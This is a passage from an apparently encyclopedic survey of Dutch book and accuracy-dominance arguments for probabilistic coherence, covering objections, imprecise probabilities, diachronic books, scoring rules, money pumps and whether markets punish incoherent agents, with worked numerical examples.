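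The repair requires a stronger version of premise 1, in which the agent must find acceptable both the fair price fixed by each credence and every better price. This requires the rule of expected value, whose application to incoherent credences is already in dispute. Even with the repair, an incoherent agent might meet only people who offer it Good Books, in which case its incoherence would make it money.

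A rational person can face a sure loss. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, a careful person would have had some credence that it wasn't. Many philosophers think that water could not have been anything else, in which case a bet that it wasn't H₂O would have lost in every possible world. Avoiding a sure loss also isn't always the best choice. Hájek points out that it is better to lose a penny for certain than to accept a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

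Betting arguments can also support conflicting rules. Shimony's stricter standard forbids bets that might lose money and can't make any, so it rules out credence 1 in any claim that could be false. But conditionalization gives credence 1 to whatever the agent learns. After learning that it is windy, the agent in the weather example would pay the full 1 for a wind ticket. John Earman saw this as a serious internal problem for people who use betting arguments to defend both rules.

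### Valuing one thing in two ways

Many defenders of the argument reply that it is meant to expose a fault in how the agent values its options, not to warn of a loss. Ramsey wrote that anyone who violated the laws of preference would choose differently depending on "the precise form in which the options were offered". Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt treat the Dutch book as a vivid illustration of this fault. In the rain example, the agent values the two tickets at 1.10 in total when it prices them separately. But together they pay exactly 1 whatever happens, and the agent values a certain payment of 1 at 1. It has therefore given the same thing two values, which Armendt calls divided-mind inconsistency.

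On this reading, premises 3 and 4 become:

- If there is a Dutch book at an agent's prices, the agent evaluates the same thing inconsistently, depending on how somebody describes it.
- An agent that does this is irrational.

It no longer matters whether there is a bettor or whether the agent could find a Good Book, since the inconsistency is there either way. But the argument still depends on the package principle, because an agent that denies that two separate prices fix a price for the pair will also deny that it has valued the pair twice.

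Some incoherent agents don't seem to give the same thing two different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because they don't know that anyone has proved it. This involves only one credence in one claim. Another example is an agent with the same credence in every claim. We could say that the first person values one proposition in two ways, since Fermat's Last Theorem and "1 = 1" are true in every possible world and so are the same proposition, but then the fault looks like ignorance of mathematics.

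Christensen objected that the reading misplaces the fault. Suppose that someone is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow. This seems to be a mistake about the weather, and it would still be one if the person had no preferences and couldn't evaluate bets. He also argued against defining beliefs partly by betting preferences. If a belief's links to other mental states define it, these should include its links to other beliefs, such as the link from "rain" to "rain or snow". But incoherence is possible only if that link can fail, and if it can, there is no reason to think that the link from beliefs to preferences can't fail too.

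Christensen's own "depragmatized" argument keeps the theorem but weakens the connection between credences and bets. It has three steps:

1. A credence sanctions certain odds as fair. Other things being equal, an agent with credence 2/3 in a claim should regard a bet on it at 2 to 1 as fair, even if it has good reasons not to bet.
2. If someone can work out, without knowing any facts about the world, how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, there is something wrong with those odds.
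3. If a single set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds, there is something wrong with the beliefs.

He offered this as some support for the probability axioms, not as a proof, because he thought the three steps were plausible independently of the axioms. He also anticipated the worry that the first step relies on expected-utility theory, which already assumes that credences are coherent. He replied that someone could see the connection between confidence and fair odds without knowing any laws of probability.

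Patrick Maher argued in 1997 that arguments of this kind beg the question against the opponents who matter most. Someone who rejects additivity can agree that 0.60 is a fair price for one ticket and 0.50 for the other, but deny that anything follows about buying both. Christensen's second and third steps again apply the package principle, this time to fairness instead of price. They treat a fault in the whole set of odds as a fault in beliefs that sanction the odds one at a time.

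In 2004 Christensen restricted the betting argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value it linearly. He argued that if incoherent beliefs are defective in a simple agent, they are defective in everyone, since other agents differ only in what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the argument shows a fault in the simple agent's beliefs and preferences taken together, not necessarily in the beliefs alone. Christensen had already acknowledged in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001) that betting arguments connect beliefs to preferences, which don't clearly belong to the study of rational belief.

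The theorems still support a conditional conclusion. If an agent uses its credences to value options by the standard rule, and the values of separate bets add up, then incoherent credences will lead it to judge each bet in some set fair, even though it can work out from those same credences that together the bets lose. This is a fault in anything that uses credences to make decisions. Showing a fault in the credences alone would require a different kind of argument, such as one from accuracy.

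### Separate buying and selling prices

All these versions of the argument assume that an agent has one price for each ticket, at which it will either buy or sell. Shopkeepers and currency dealers don't trade like this, and an agent with little evidence has no obvious reason to either. In the statistician Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities, an agent has two prices for a ticket, the highest at which it will buy and the lowest at which it will sell, and it doesn't trade at prices between them.

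Suppose an agent has these prices:

| Ticket | Buys at or below | Sells at or above |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| No rain | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A bettor who sells this agent both tickets collects at most 0.80 and pays out 1. A bettor who buys both pays at least 1.20 and collects 1. Buying a rain ticket from the agent and selling it back costs the bettor 0.20. No Dutch book is possible, although the agent has no single credence in rain.

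In general, an agent with two prices for each claim is safe from a sure loss exactly when at least one probability distribution gives every claim a probability no lower than its buying price and no higher than its selling price. Here any probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.7 fits. One such distribution is enough because, under it, every trade the agent accepts has an expected value of zero or more, so the trades can't add up to a loss in every atom. The condition still rules out an agent that would buy the rain ticket for 0.60 and the no-rain ticket for 0.50, however high its selling prices are.

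Walley also imposed a stricter requirement, that each price take account of what the others imply. An agent can violate it without being open to a Dutch book. Suppose the agent still buys the rain ticket for 0.50 but now sells the no-rain ticket only for 0.70 or more. Buying the rain ticket at 0.50 gains it 0.50 if it rains and loses it 0.50 if it doesn't. Selling the no-rain ticket at 0.50 would have the same result, but the agent refuses. No bettor can make a sure profit from these prices, yet the agent accepts a trade under one description and rejects it under another.

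The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that rational agents need precise credences. It shows only that agents with a single price for each claim need a single probability distribution, and the view that every rational agent must have such prices needs a separate argument. But avoiding sure loss is a very low standard for agents with separate buying and selling prices. An agent that buys every ticket only at 0 and sells only at 1 meets that standard, even though its prices don't reflect an opinion about anything.

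### Disagreeing with one's later self

All of these objections also apply to the book over time, which has some of its own. In the weather example, the agent planned to keep its credence in rain at 0.6 after learning that it was windy, although its conditional credence was 0.8. Christensen questioned whether this kind of disagreement is irrational, arguing that a person's credences on Monday and Tuesday need not agree any more than those of a husband and wife. Suppose that a husband has credence 0.6 in rain and his wife has 0.8. A bettor can buy a rain ticket from him for 0.60 and sell it to her for 0.80, so the couple is certain to lose 0.20, but neither of them is irrational.

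Skyrms and Armendt replied that the conflict already exists on Monday, when the agent has both its credences and its rule for changing them. According to Skyrms, having a rule amounts to having prices for conditional bets. The agent therefore values the conditional rain ticket at 0.80 under its credences and at 0.60 under its rule.

Christensen answered that someone can have a rule for changing beliefs without being willing to bet now at the corresponding prices. A person might be disposed to feel a rush of hope on hearing that a friend is trying to quit smoking, and to become confident that the friend will succeed. It doesn't follow that he would bet on it now. Armendt's version requires a commitment to the rule, which this person lacks, but Christensen thought that even someone with that commitment might refuse the corresponding bets. He used Maher's example of a superior being who offers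 someone eternal bliss for coming to believe that pigs can fly. The person might sensibly commit himself to taking a drug that produces the belief, but he wouldn't want to bet on flying pigs today.

Isaac Levi and Maher objected that a sophisticated agent would see the later bets coming and refuse the first one. In 1993, Skyrms described a way for the bettor to ensure that the agent loses anyway. Maher then argued that accepting a sure loss isn't irrational in itself. In his view, the irrational thing is to choose an option when another available one would turn out better whatever happened.

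A further worry is that the argument proves too much. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used a book of the same form to defend a principle he called Reflection, which requires that

Cr(X given that my later credence in X will be r) = r.

An agent that satisfies Reflection treats its later self as an expert. If it is sure that tomorrow its credence in rain will be 0.8, its credence in rain is 0.8 today. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, notes that most philosophers find Reflection implausible, and Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six types. In Christensen's counterexample, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you are about to take it, Reflection requires you to be 99 percent confident now. In William Talbott's, you are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that you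 will eventually remember only that you have it 10 percent of the time. Reflection then requires your current credence that you are eating spaghetti to be 0.1.

Yet people who sensibly violate Reflection are open to a sure loss. Suppose you are certain to take LSQ and now have credence 0.01 that you will be able to fly. A bettor buys a ticket on it from you today for 0.01 and sells it back to you tomorrow for 0.99. You lose 0.98 whether or not you can fly. If it is irrational to be open to a sure loss, you are irrational for expecting the drug to work. If it isn't, the book against people who don't conditionalize doesn't seem to show that they are irrational either.

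Briggs tries to keep the argument for conditionalization and reject the one for Reflection by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. A plan to violate conditionalization conflicts with the planner's own present view of the evidence, whereas someone who violates Reflection may only expect to reason badly later, and recognizing this is a kind of modesty. Briggs also rejects Christensen's comparison of a person's earlier and later selves to a married couple. People need some agreement between those selves in order to plan and draw inferences, so a person's credences on two days should fit together better than those of two strangers.

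The distinction suggests a weaker principle, which Briggs calls Qualified Reflection: an agent should obey Reflection if it is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. Given some idealizing assumptions, this follows from the probability axioms. In the weather example, an agent that is certain to conditionalize will have credence 0.8 in rain tomorrow if and only if it is windy. Supposing that its later credence will be 0.8 therefore amounts to supposing that it will be windy, and its present credence in rain given wind is already 0.8. If several pieces of evidence would all lead to the same credence r, its present credence given that it learns one of them is an average of values that all equal r, so it is also r. This connection fails in LSQ, because a later credence of 0.99 in flying would indicate the presence of a drug rather than evidence about flying.

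Briggs proposed a "suppositional test" to separate the two kinds of book. By this test, agents who violate conditionalization are incoherent, while those who violate Reflection may only doubt themselves. Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that the test sets the standard for coherence too high and counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. If Mahtani is right, defenders of conditionalization need another explanation of why only one kind of book reveals a fault.

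The argument for conditionalization also depends on the assumption that the possible pieces of evidence an agent could learn exclude one another. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch books and evidential import*, argues that we can't relax this assumption. Without it, conditionalizing is neither necessary nor sufficient for being safe from a sure loss.

A game with three boxes shows how an agent can lose money by conditionalizing. One box contains a prize, and the agent has credence 1/3 in each. Someone who knows where the prize is will truthfully tell the agent either "it isn't in box 2" or "it isn't in box 3". Both statements are true if the prize is in box 1, so they don't exclude each other. If the agent conditionalizes on either one, its credence in box 1 rises to 1/2. A bettor can therefore buy a ticket on box 1 from the agent for 1/3 beforehand and sell it back for 1/2 afterwards, for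 a sure profit of 1/6.

The natural defence is that the agent has described its evidence badly. It learned that the person *said* "it isn't in box 3", and it could not also have heard the other statement. If the speaker picks at random when both statements are true, conditionalizing on what was said leaves the credence in box 1 at 1/3, and the bettor makes nothing. This defence works when the agent can list in advance everything it might hear. Gallow argues that in some situations an agent's evidence really overlaps, and that we then have to choose between two attractive ideas. One is that openness to a sure loss is irrational. The other is that rational changes of belief depend only on the agent's earlier beliefs and its evidence.

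## Is there a case for coherence that does not depend on betting?

The betting arguments show at most a fault in an agent's beliefs and preferences taken together. But some incoherence looks like a mistake even if nobody ever bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of someone who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. According to the accuracy argument, these credences are mistaken because a different set would be closer to the truth however the die lands.

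### Measuring distance from the truth

The usual measure is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade weather forecasts. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, squares the difference between each credence and that number, and adds up the squares. Lower scores are better. If it rains, the agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.41. Here are the scores of that agent and three coherent ones.

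| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The credences in the second row are closer to the truth than those in the first in every possible outcome, which is called accuracy dominance. The agent can work this out without looking at a forecast.

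De Finetti proved in 1974 that an agent's credences are incoherent exactly when some other set of credences would get a better Brier score however the world turns out. He thought of the score as a practical penalty, such as a fine. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce reinterpreted it as a measure of how good credences are as beliefs, which turned the theorem into an argument about rational belief. His proof assumed that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy meets several conditions. He later conceded in *Accuracy and Coherence* that some of these conditions were poorly justified and stronger than he needed.

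Most later versions use a single main condition, strict propriety. A scoring rule gives a penalty s(1, x) for credence x in a true claim and s(0, x) for credence x in a false one. It is strictly proper if, for every probability p, the expected penalty

p·s(1, x) + (1 − p)·s(0, x)

is smallest when x = p and at no other value. An agent with credence 0.6 then expects its own credence to score better than any other. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with someone who has credence 0.6 but announces 0.65. Under the Brier score the expected penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.2425. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, it would fall from 0.48 to 0.47, so that rule is not proper.

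### Why incoherent credences are always dominated

The proof for the Brier score uses the same geometry as the Dutch book theorem. The agent's credences are a point c, and each atom is a point w. The Brier score in an atom is the squared distance from c to w. Projection replaces c with the nearest coherent point, c*. Some engineers apply it to the outputs of language models. Let S = c − c*, and write |S|² for the sum of its squared coordinates.

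1. Expanding the square gives |c − w|² = |c* − w|² + |S|² − 2S·(w − c*).
2. For every atom, S·(w − c*) is at most 0, as in the Dutch book proof, because c* is the nearest coherent point.
3. The score of c is therefore higher than the score of c* by at least |S|² in every atom.

The lines from c* to c and from c* to w meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the side from c to w is the longest in the triangle. In the rain example, |S|² is 0.005, which is the improvement in the table. The Dutch book proof used the coordinates of S as stakes, and the agent's guaranteed loss was also at least |S|².

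Coherent credences have no such rival. If c is coherent, it is a weighted average of the atoms' points. When the scores of c and any other credences g are averaged across the atoms with those same weights, the average for g is higher by |g − c|², so g must have a worse score than c in at least one atom.

Predd and colleagues proved both halves for every continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up a separate score for each claim. Each such rule corresponds to a curve that bends upwards everywhere. Apart from a constant, the penalty for credence x is the gap, at the claim's truth value, between the curve and its tangent at x. For the Brier score, the curve is the parabola x² and the gap is the squared distance. The same proof works when this gap, called a Bregman divergence, replaces squared distance. The nearest coherent point c* again has a lower penalty than c in every atom, by at least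 the divergence between the two.

The result doesn't depend on adding up separate scores, a step that may seem to bring back the package principle, by which the prices of separate bets add up. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, extended the theorem to strictly proper rules that are not sums of separate scores.

### Which coherent credences should the agent adopt?

The theorem shows that better credences exist, but the scoring rule determines which ones they are. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. By the Brier score, the nearest coherent credences are 0.7 and 0.3. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, assigns a penalty of −ln x for credence x in a true claim and −ln(1 − x) for credence x in a false one. By this score, the nearest coherent credences are 0.75 and 0.25. These dominate the agent's credences by the logarithmic score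 but not by the Brier score, which gives them a penalty of 1.125 if it stays dry, compared with 1.06 for the agent's credences.

Some incoherent sets of credences are more accurate than some coherent ones. Suppose the real chance of rain is 0.6. A coherent agent with credences of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain has an expected score of 0.98, which is twice as bad as the 0.49 of an incoherent agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5. Other coherent credences would have scored slightly better than the incoherent agent's whether or not it rained, but this coherent agent does worse because its credence in rain is far from the real chance.

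An agent may even have good reason not to adopt any of the credences that dominate its own. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* describes Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but has credence 0.2 in heads and also 0.2 in tails. His Brier score is 0.68 either way. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5 either way, so they dominate his, but they don't reflect what he knows about the coin. He should have 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails. These credences don't dominate his, because they would score 1.28 if the coin lands heads, but they would score 0.08 if it lands tails, and their expected score is 0.32. Konek quotes Joyce's comparison with the weather in Churchill, Manitoba, which is better than the weather at Vostok in Antarctica in every season, though that is no reason to recommend Churchill.

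### Why these scoring rules?

The argument is only as strong as the case for measuring inaccuracy with a strictly proper rule. Patrick Maher defended the absolute difference between credence and truth value as a more natural measure. By that measure, the argument fails even in the rain example. The agent's scores in the two atoms add up to 2 whatever its credences are, so any improvement in one atom is matched by an equal loss in the other, and no set of credences dominates another.

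Joyce replies with the example of a fair die. An agent with credence 1/6 in each face has a total distance from the truth of 10/6, however the die lands. An agent with credence 0 in every face has a total distance of only 1. By this measure, the second agent is always more accurate, even though its credences imply that the die will land on no face. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the first agent ahead, with 0.83 against 1. This is a strong reason to reject Maher's measure, but it doesn't show that only strictly proper rules are acceptable.

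Joyce adapts an argument from Allan Gibbard to defend the requirement that the scoring rule be strictly proper. Under a rule that isn't, some coherent agents expect other credences to be at least as accurate as their own, or even more accurate. Joyce compares such an agent to someone who believes "X, but I don't believe X". Any coherent credences could also be the right ones to have, because someone might know that those numbers are the objective chances and know nothing else relevant. A rule that undermines them would therefore count against credences that fit the evidence perfectly.

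John Norton objected that strict propriety, a condition on measures of accuracy, unfairly favors coherence. It guarantees that people with coherent credences expect their own credences to be the most accurate, but offers no such guarantee for incoherent credences. Pruss develops the objection by considering someone who rejects the probability axioms and uses another method to compute expected values from certain incoherent credences. That person can make decisions while avoiding every Dutch book and some of the dominance arguments. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for coherence, but not very much.

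Joyce's version of the argument makes weaker assumptions. It assumes that the score is finite and continuous and improves whenever credences move closer to the truth. It also assumes that no rival can do at least as well as a coherent set of credences in every atom. From these assumptions he proves that every incoherent set of credences in the atoms is dominated by a coherent one. He admits that the last assumption is surprisingly powerful. But a critic who rejects it has to accept a measure on which some probability distributions are unreasonable before any evidence comes in, even for an agent who knows that they match the chances. That seems harder to defend than rejecting strict propriety.

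Aaron Bronfman raised a different problem, which is that a different coherent rival may dominate the agent's credences under each reasonable scoring rule, with no rival dominating under all of them. Any change would then risk making the agent less accurate by some reasonable standard. Joyce answers that the problem disappears if one rule is correct in each context, even if we don't know which. Where only accuracy matters, he favours the Brier score, partly because its average over claims is the sum of two things worth measuring, calibration error and how badly the credences separate truths from falsehoods. A calibrated model that gives 0.7 to every claim still has an average score of 0.21, because it doesn't separate true claims from false ones.

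Accuracy may also not be all that matters in a belief. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue that the history of science is full of counterexamples to the standard scoring rules as measures of epistemic value. The Brier score can get worse when scientists eliminate a false theory. Suppose three rival theories have credences 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and the first is true. An experiment refutes the third, and conditionalization gives 1/4, 3/4 and 0. The scientists have ruled out a falsehood and become more confident in the truth, yet their Brier score worsens from 1.10 to 1.125 because their credence in the second theory, which is also false, has risen a lot. The logarithmic score improves in this case, from 3.07 to 2.77.

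A more basic worry is that "closer to the truth" may have no fixed meaning. *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2022) adapts David Miller's argument that which of two predictions is more accurate depends on the language used to state them. If this applies to credences too, a dominance result may hold only under one way of describing the claims.

These objections weaken the accuracy argument as a proof that every rational agent must be coherent. They matter less for someone who has already chosen to grade forecasts by the Brier score, since the theorem then implies that incoherence reduces accuracy by that standard.

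### Is partial coherence worth having?

No person with thousands of opinions is fully coherent, but Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed that getting closer to coherence can still help if the agent moves in the right direction. If it moves a fraction t of the way along the straight line from c to c*, the proof above shows that its Brier score falls by at least t(2 − t)|S|² in every atom. Moving halfway therefore gives three quarters of the improvement guaranteed by moving all the way. In the rain example, the halfway point is 0.575 and 0.475, and the scores fall from 0.41 and 0.61 to 0.40625 and 0.60625.

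The same move reduces the sure loss. If the arbitrage profit is d, some coherent credences q are within d of the agent's on every claim. When the agent moves a fraction t of the way to c*, moving q by the same fraction keeps it coherent and within (1 − t)d of the agent's new credences. So moving halfway to c* at least halves the arbitrage profit. In the rain example, the profit drops from 0.05 to 0.025.

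Other ways of becoming less incoherent don't carry this guarantee. Moving from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.55 also halves the arbitrage profit, but if it rains, the Brier score worsens from 0.41 to 0.5525. Even becoming fully coherent can worsen the score. If the agent keeps 0.6 for rain and changes the other credence to 0.4, its credences are coherent, but its score worsens from 0.61 to 0.72 if there is no rain.

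Which violations the agent repairs can also matter. Suppose it has credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in rain and no rain, and the same credences in an unrelated claim and its negation. Projecting only the first pair improves the Brier score by 0.005, but the arbitrage profit, which is the agent's worst sure loss per unit of stake, remains 0.05 because a bettor can put the whole stake on the second pair. The agent has to repair both pairs to reduce that loss.

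An agent can become more accurate by enforcing only some of the coherence constraints. Dragonevskiy (2026) shows in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that projecting an agent's credences onto any convex set that contains all the coherent ones improves its Brier score in every atom, even if the repair breaks a rule that the agent previously satisfied. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain, 0.5 in no rain and 0.58 in "rain and wind". Projecting the first two credences so that they sum to 1 lowers rain to 0.55, below the credence in "rain and wind". The total Brier score still improves, falling by 0.005 in every atom.

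Gains in coherence may not last once the agent starts learning. Babic objects that comparisons of rationality between incoherent agents depend too much on luck, since the evidence they happen to receive can make them more or less coherent. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in wind but only 0.2 in "wind and rain" and 0.2 in "wind and no rain". Its credence in no wind is also 0.5, split evenly between rain and no rain, so those credences fit together. The arbitrage profit is about 0.033. When the agent learns whether there is wind, it divides the relevant pair of credences by 0.5, as conditionalization requires. If there is no wind, its credences in rain and no rain become 0.5 each, which is coherent. If there is wind, they become 0.4 each, and the arbitrage profit triples to 0.1.

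Less exposure to sure losses also doesn't mean better decisions. Konek gives Joshua, whose credence in heads is 0.2, a choice between two options. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. At the coin's true chances, their expected values are 3.8 and 4.6, so the second is better. Joshua picks it if he relies on his credence in heads. Moving his credences in heads and tails towards 0.5 each is certain to make him more accurate and reduces his sure loss, but he switches to the worse option once his credence in heads passes 1/3. If he relies on his credence in tails instead, he picks the worse option from the start and never switches, because the move doesn't raise that credence above the required 2/3.

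By contrast, moving towards the known chances of 0.2 and 0.8 can't worsen the expected result of any choice between two options that depends on the coin. Konek therefore proposes measuring practical value with a strictly proper scoring rule too, instead of by the size of the sure loss. If the rules for accuracy and practical value are similar enough, at least one way of moving towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both.

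## Are incoherent agents exploitable or merely suboptimal?

People who call an incoherent agent exploitable may mean that a Dutch book against it exists in theory, which de Finetti's theorem guarantees. They may instead mean that a bettor could carry out the book and keep the money, or that the agent does worse than it could have even when nobody is betting against it.

Incoherent forecasts can imply a guaranteed profit even when nobody can collect it. Andrews and Sarkar calculate such profits against language models' stock forecasts, but nobody can trade at the prices those forecasts imply, so the profits only measure incoherence.

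### What a bettor needs

The bettor in the rain example sells the agent one ticket on rain for 0.60 and one on no rain for 0.50, and keeps 0.10. This works only if the agent acts on its stated credences. An agent that says 0.6 but never pays more than 0.50 for the rain ticket avoids this sure loss. The agent must also be willing to take either side, since the bettor would have to buy the tickets if the credences summed to less than 1. And the bettor has to know the agent's prices, because taking the wrong side of both tickets would give the agent a sure profit.

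The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes the threat to an incoherent agent as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent does. This condition matters because a bettor who knew more, for example from a better weather forecast, could make money from a coherent agent too.

Exploiting a small incoherence also requires large stakes. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock example, the guaranteed profit was about 1.1 cents per dollar of stake. To make 1,000 dollars, a bettor would have to trade tickets with a total face value of about 90,000 dollars, and a fee of 2 cents per dollar of face value would turn the profit into a loss. The bettor could instead make smaller sets of bets many times, but then the agent would have many chances to notice that it keeps losing.

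Whether a language model could detect that it is being exploited depends on how people use it. Andrews and Sarkar asked the model each question in a separate session, with no access to its other answers, to mimic questions from unconnected users. A model used this way can't detect that three tickets cancel out, but the company running it could if it kept a record of every trade.

### Ways to block a book

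The simplest defence is for the agent to buy a ticket only at a price below its credence by some margin, and to sell only at a price above its credence by the same margin. A margin equal to its arbitrage profit d is enough. Some coherent credences q lie within d of the agent's on every claim, so every trade the agent still accepts has an expected value of zero or more under q, and such trades can't add up to a loss in every atom. In the rain example the margin is 0.05, so the agent pays at most 0.55 and 0.45 for the two tickets, or 1 in total.

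This agent misses any trade whose advantage is smaller than the margin. It also has to know how incoherent it is across all the claims a bettor might use, and the margin it needs can grow with the number of claims.

An agent that gives up the package principle can decline the second ticket once it holds the first, but which ticket it ends up with then depends on the order of the offers. If the bettor offers the no-rain ticket first, the agent buys it for 0.50 and declines the other. If the real chance of rain is 0.6, the no-rain ticket is worth only 0.40 on average, so the agent avoids a sure loss but still loses 0.10 on average.

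An agent that looks ahead can't always avoid a money pump, a series of trades that exploits inconsistent preferences. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) groups money pumps with Dutch books because both are used to judge an agent's attitudes by the choices they lead to. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean repeatedly charges the professor a fee to switch to a contract the professor prefers, until the professor has the original contract again and is 60 dollars poorer.

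A professor who foresaw this would stop trading, but other versions work even on an agent with foresight. Suppose the dean explains all the following choices in advance. The professor can take A now for a small fee, or wait. After waiting, the professor can take B or wait again, and after waiting again must choose between C and A. The professor would choose C at the last step, and so would take B at the step before, because the professor prefers B to C. The choice at the start is therefore between paying for A and getting B for free. The professor pays the fee, although waiting twice and then choosing A would have been free.

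A professor who stuck to a plan could wait twice and then take A. But this means choosing A at the last step while preferring C, and Gustafsson sees problems with that defence.

A fixed policy can also block the Dutch book over time. In the earlier weather example, the agent's credence in rain given wind was 0.8, but it planned to stay at 0.6 after learning that it was windy. The agent could commit today to selling a rain ticket tomorrow for no less than 0.80 if it is windy. The bettor then has no sure profit. The agent can keep its credence of 0.6, but the policy works by making its behaviour coherent, because it trades as if it had conditionalized.

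### Losses without an opponent

Many decisions resemble bets, even though nobody is betting against the agent and the agent can't refuse. Suppose a farmer has hay worth 1 that rain will ruin unless it is covered, and seedlings worth 1 that will die in dry weather unless they are watered. Covering costs 0.58 and watering costs 0.48. The farmer has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, so covering and watering both look worthwhile. The table gives the total cost of each policy, including lost crops.

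| Policy | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cover and water | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Cover only | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Water only | 1.48 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The farmer takes both precautions and, whatever the weather, is 0.06 worse off than if they had done nothing. "Neither" dominates "cover and water", meaning it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one.

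The other three policies are each best for some probability of rain. Covering alone is best above 0.58, watering alone is best below 0.52, and doing neither is best in between. No probability makes it best to do both. This is an instance of the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. For finitely many states, observations and actions, it says that no other policy dominates a policy π exactly when there are probabilities wₛ, all above 0 and summing to 1, such that

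Σₛ wₛ u(π, s) ≥ Σₛ wₛ u(π′, s) for every other policy π′,

where u(π, s) is the utility of following π in state s. A policy here says what to do after each possible observation, and it may include random choices.

One direction is easy to prove. A policy that dominated π would have a higher average utility under any positive weights, so π could not maximize it. The other direction again uses geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its utilities in each state, and because the agent can randomize, these points form a convex set. An undominated policy is on the edge of the set, and the slope of a boundary through that point gives the probabilities.

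The theorem assumes that a single number measures how good each outcome is, so the agent can compare any two outcomes. It doesn't determine which probabilities the agent should use, so a farmer who is badly wrong about the weather can satisfy it. It applies to what an agent does, which may not match the agent's stated credences. A farmer could state credences of 0.6 and 0.5, then do neither job and avoid the dominated policy.

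An incoherent agent usually loses much less when no opponent is choosing the prices. Suppose the costs of covering and watering vary independently from day to day, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The incoherent farmer covers the hay when that costs less than 0.6 and waters the seedlings when that costs less than 0.5. The farmer does both at a total cost above 1 on only one day in 200.

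We can also compare the farmer's whole policy with that of a coherent farmer whose credences are 0.55 and 0.45. If a farmer takes a precaution whenever its cost is below p, the average shortfall from perfect foresight is half the Brier score, or (1 − p)²/2 when the precaution is needed and p²/2 when it isn't. Moving to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the Brier score by 0.005, so it saves 0.0025 a day whether or not it rains. A bettor who set the prices could take 0.10 a day from the incoherent farmer.

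Being wrong can lead to far larger losses than being incoherent. If the chance of rain is 0.6, the incoherent farmer loses an average of 0.005 a day compared with a farmer who knows that chance. A coherent farmer with credences of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain loses 0.25, or 50 times as much.

### Does competition punish incoherence?

David Laibson and Leeat Yariv argued in *Safety in Markets* (2007) that competition among profit-seekers can protect exploitable agents. They modelled consumers whose preferences change inconsistently over time and who may mispredict their own later behaviour. A monopolist could exploit these consumers, but in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that simply reduces what she owns.

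In the rain example, one bettor would sell the agent the two tickets for 1.10. A rival could sell the same pair for 1.05 and still make a profit, and others could undercut the rival until the price falls to about 1. The agent then pays about 1 for tickets that return 1. This protection depends on several bettors knowing about the agent and competing for its business. Competition removes the bettor's profit, but it wouldn't help the farmer, whose loss came from the cost of doing two jobs when neither was worthwhile.

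People with wrong beliefs can still do badly in markets, even if their beliefs are coherent. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) studied which traders survive in the long run. When traders can insure against every outcome, survival depends only on their beliefs and their patience, and among equally patient traders, those with more accurate beliefs do better.

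Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and each divides it every day between rain and no-rain tickets in proportion to their credences, as someone with logarithmic utility would. The real chance of rain is 0.6. The first trader has credence 0.6 in rain and the second has 0.5. Every rainy day multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 0.6/0.5, and every dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5. After 60 rainy days and 40 dry ones, the first trader is about 7.5 times as rich, even though the second was coherent throughout and nobody made a Dutch book.

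Blume and Easley also found that this selection can fail when traders can't insure against every outcome, and that a patient trader can outlast an impatient one with better beliefs. Incoherent traders therefore sometimes survive while coherent ones are driven out, so competition is a weak reason to expect surviving agents to be coherent.

### Will capable agents look coherent?

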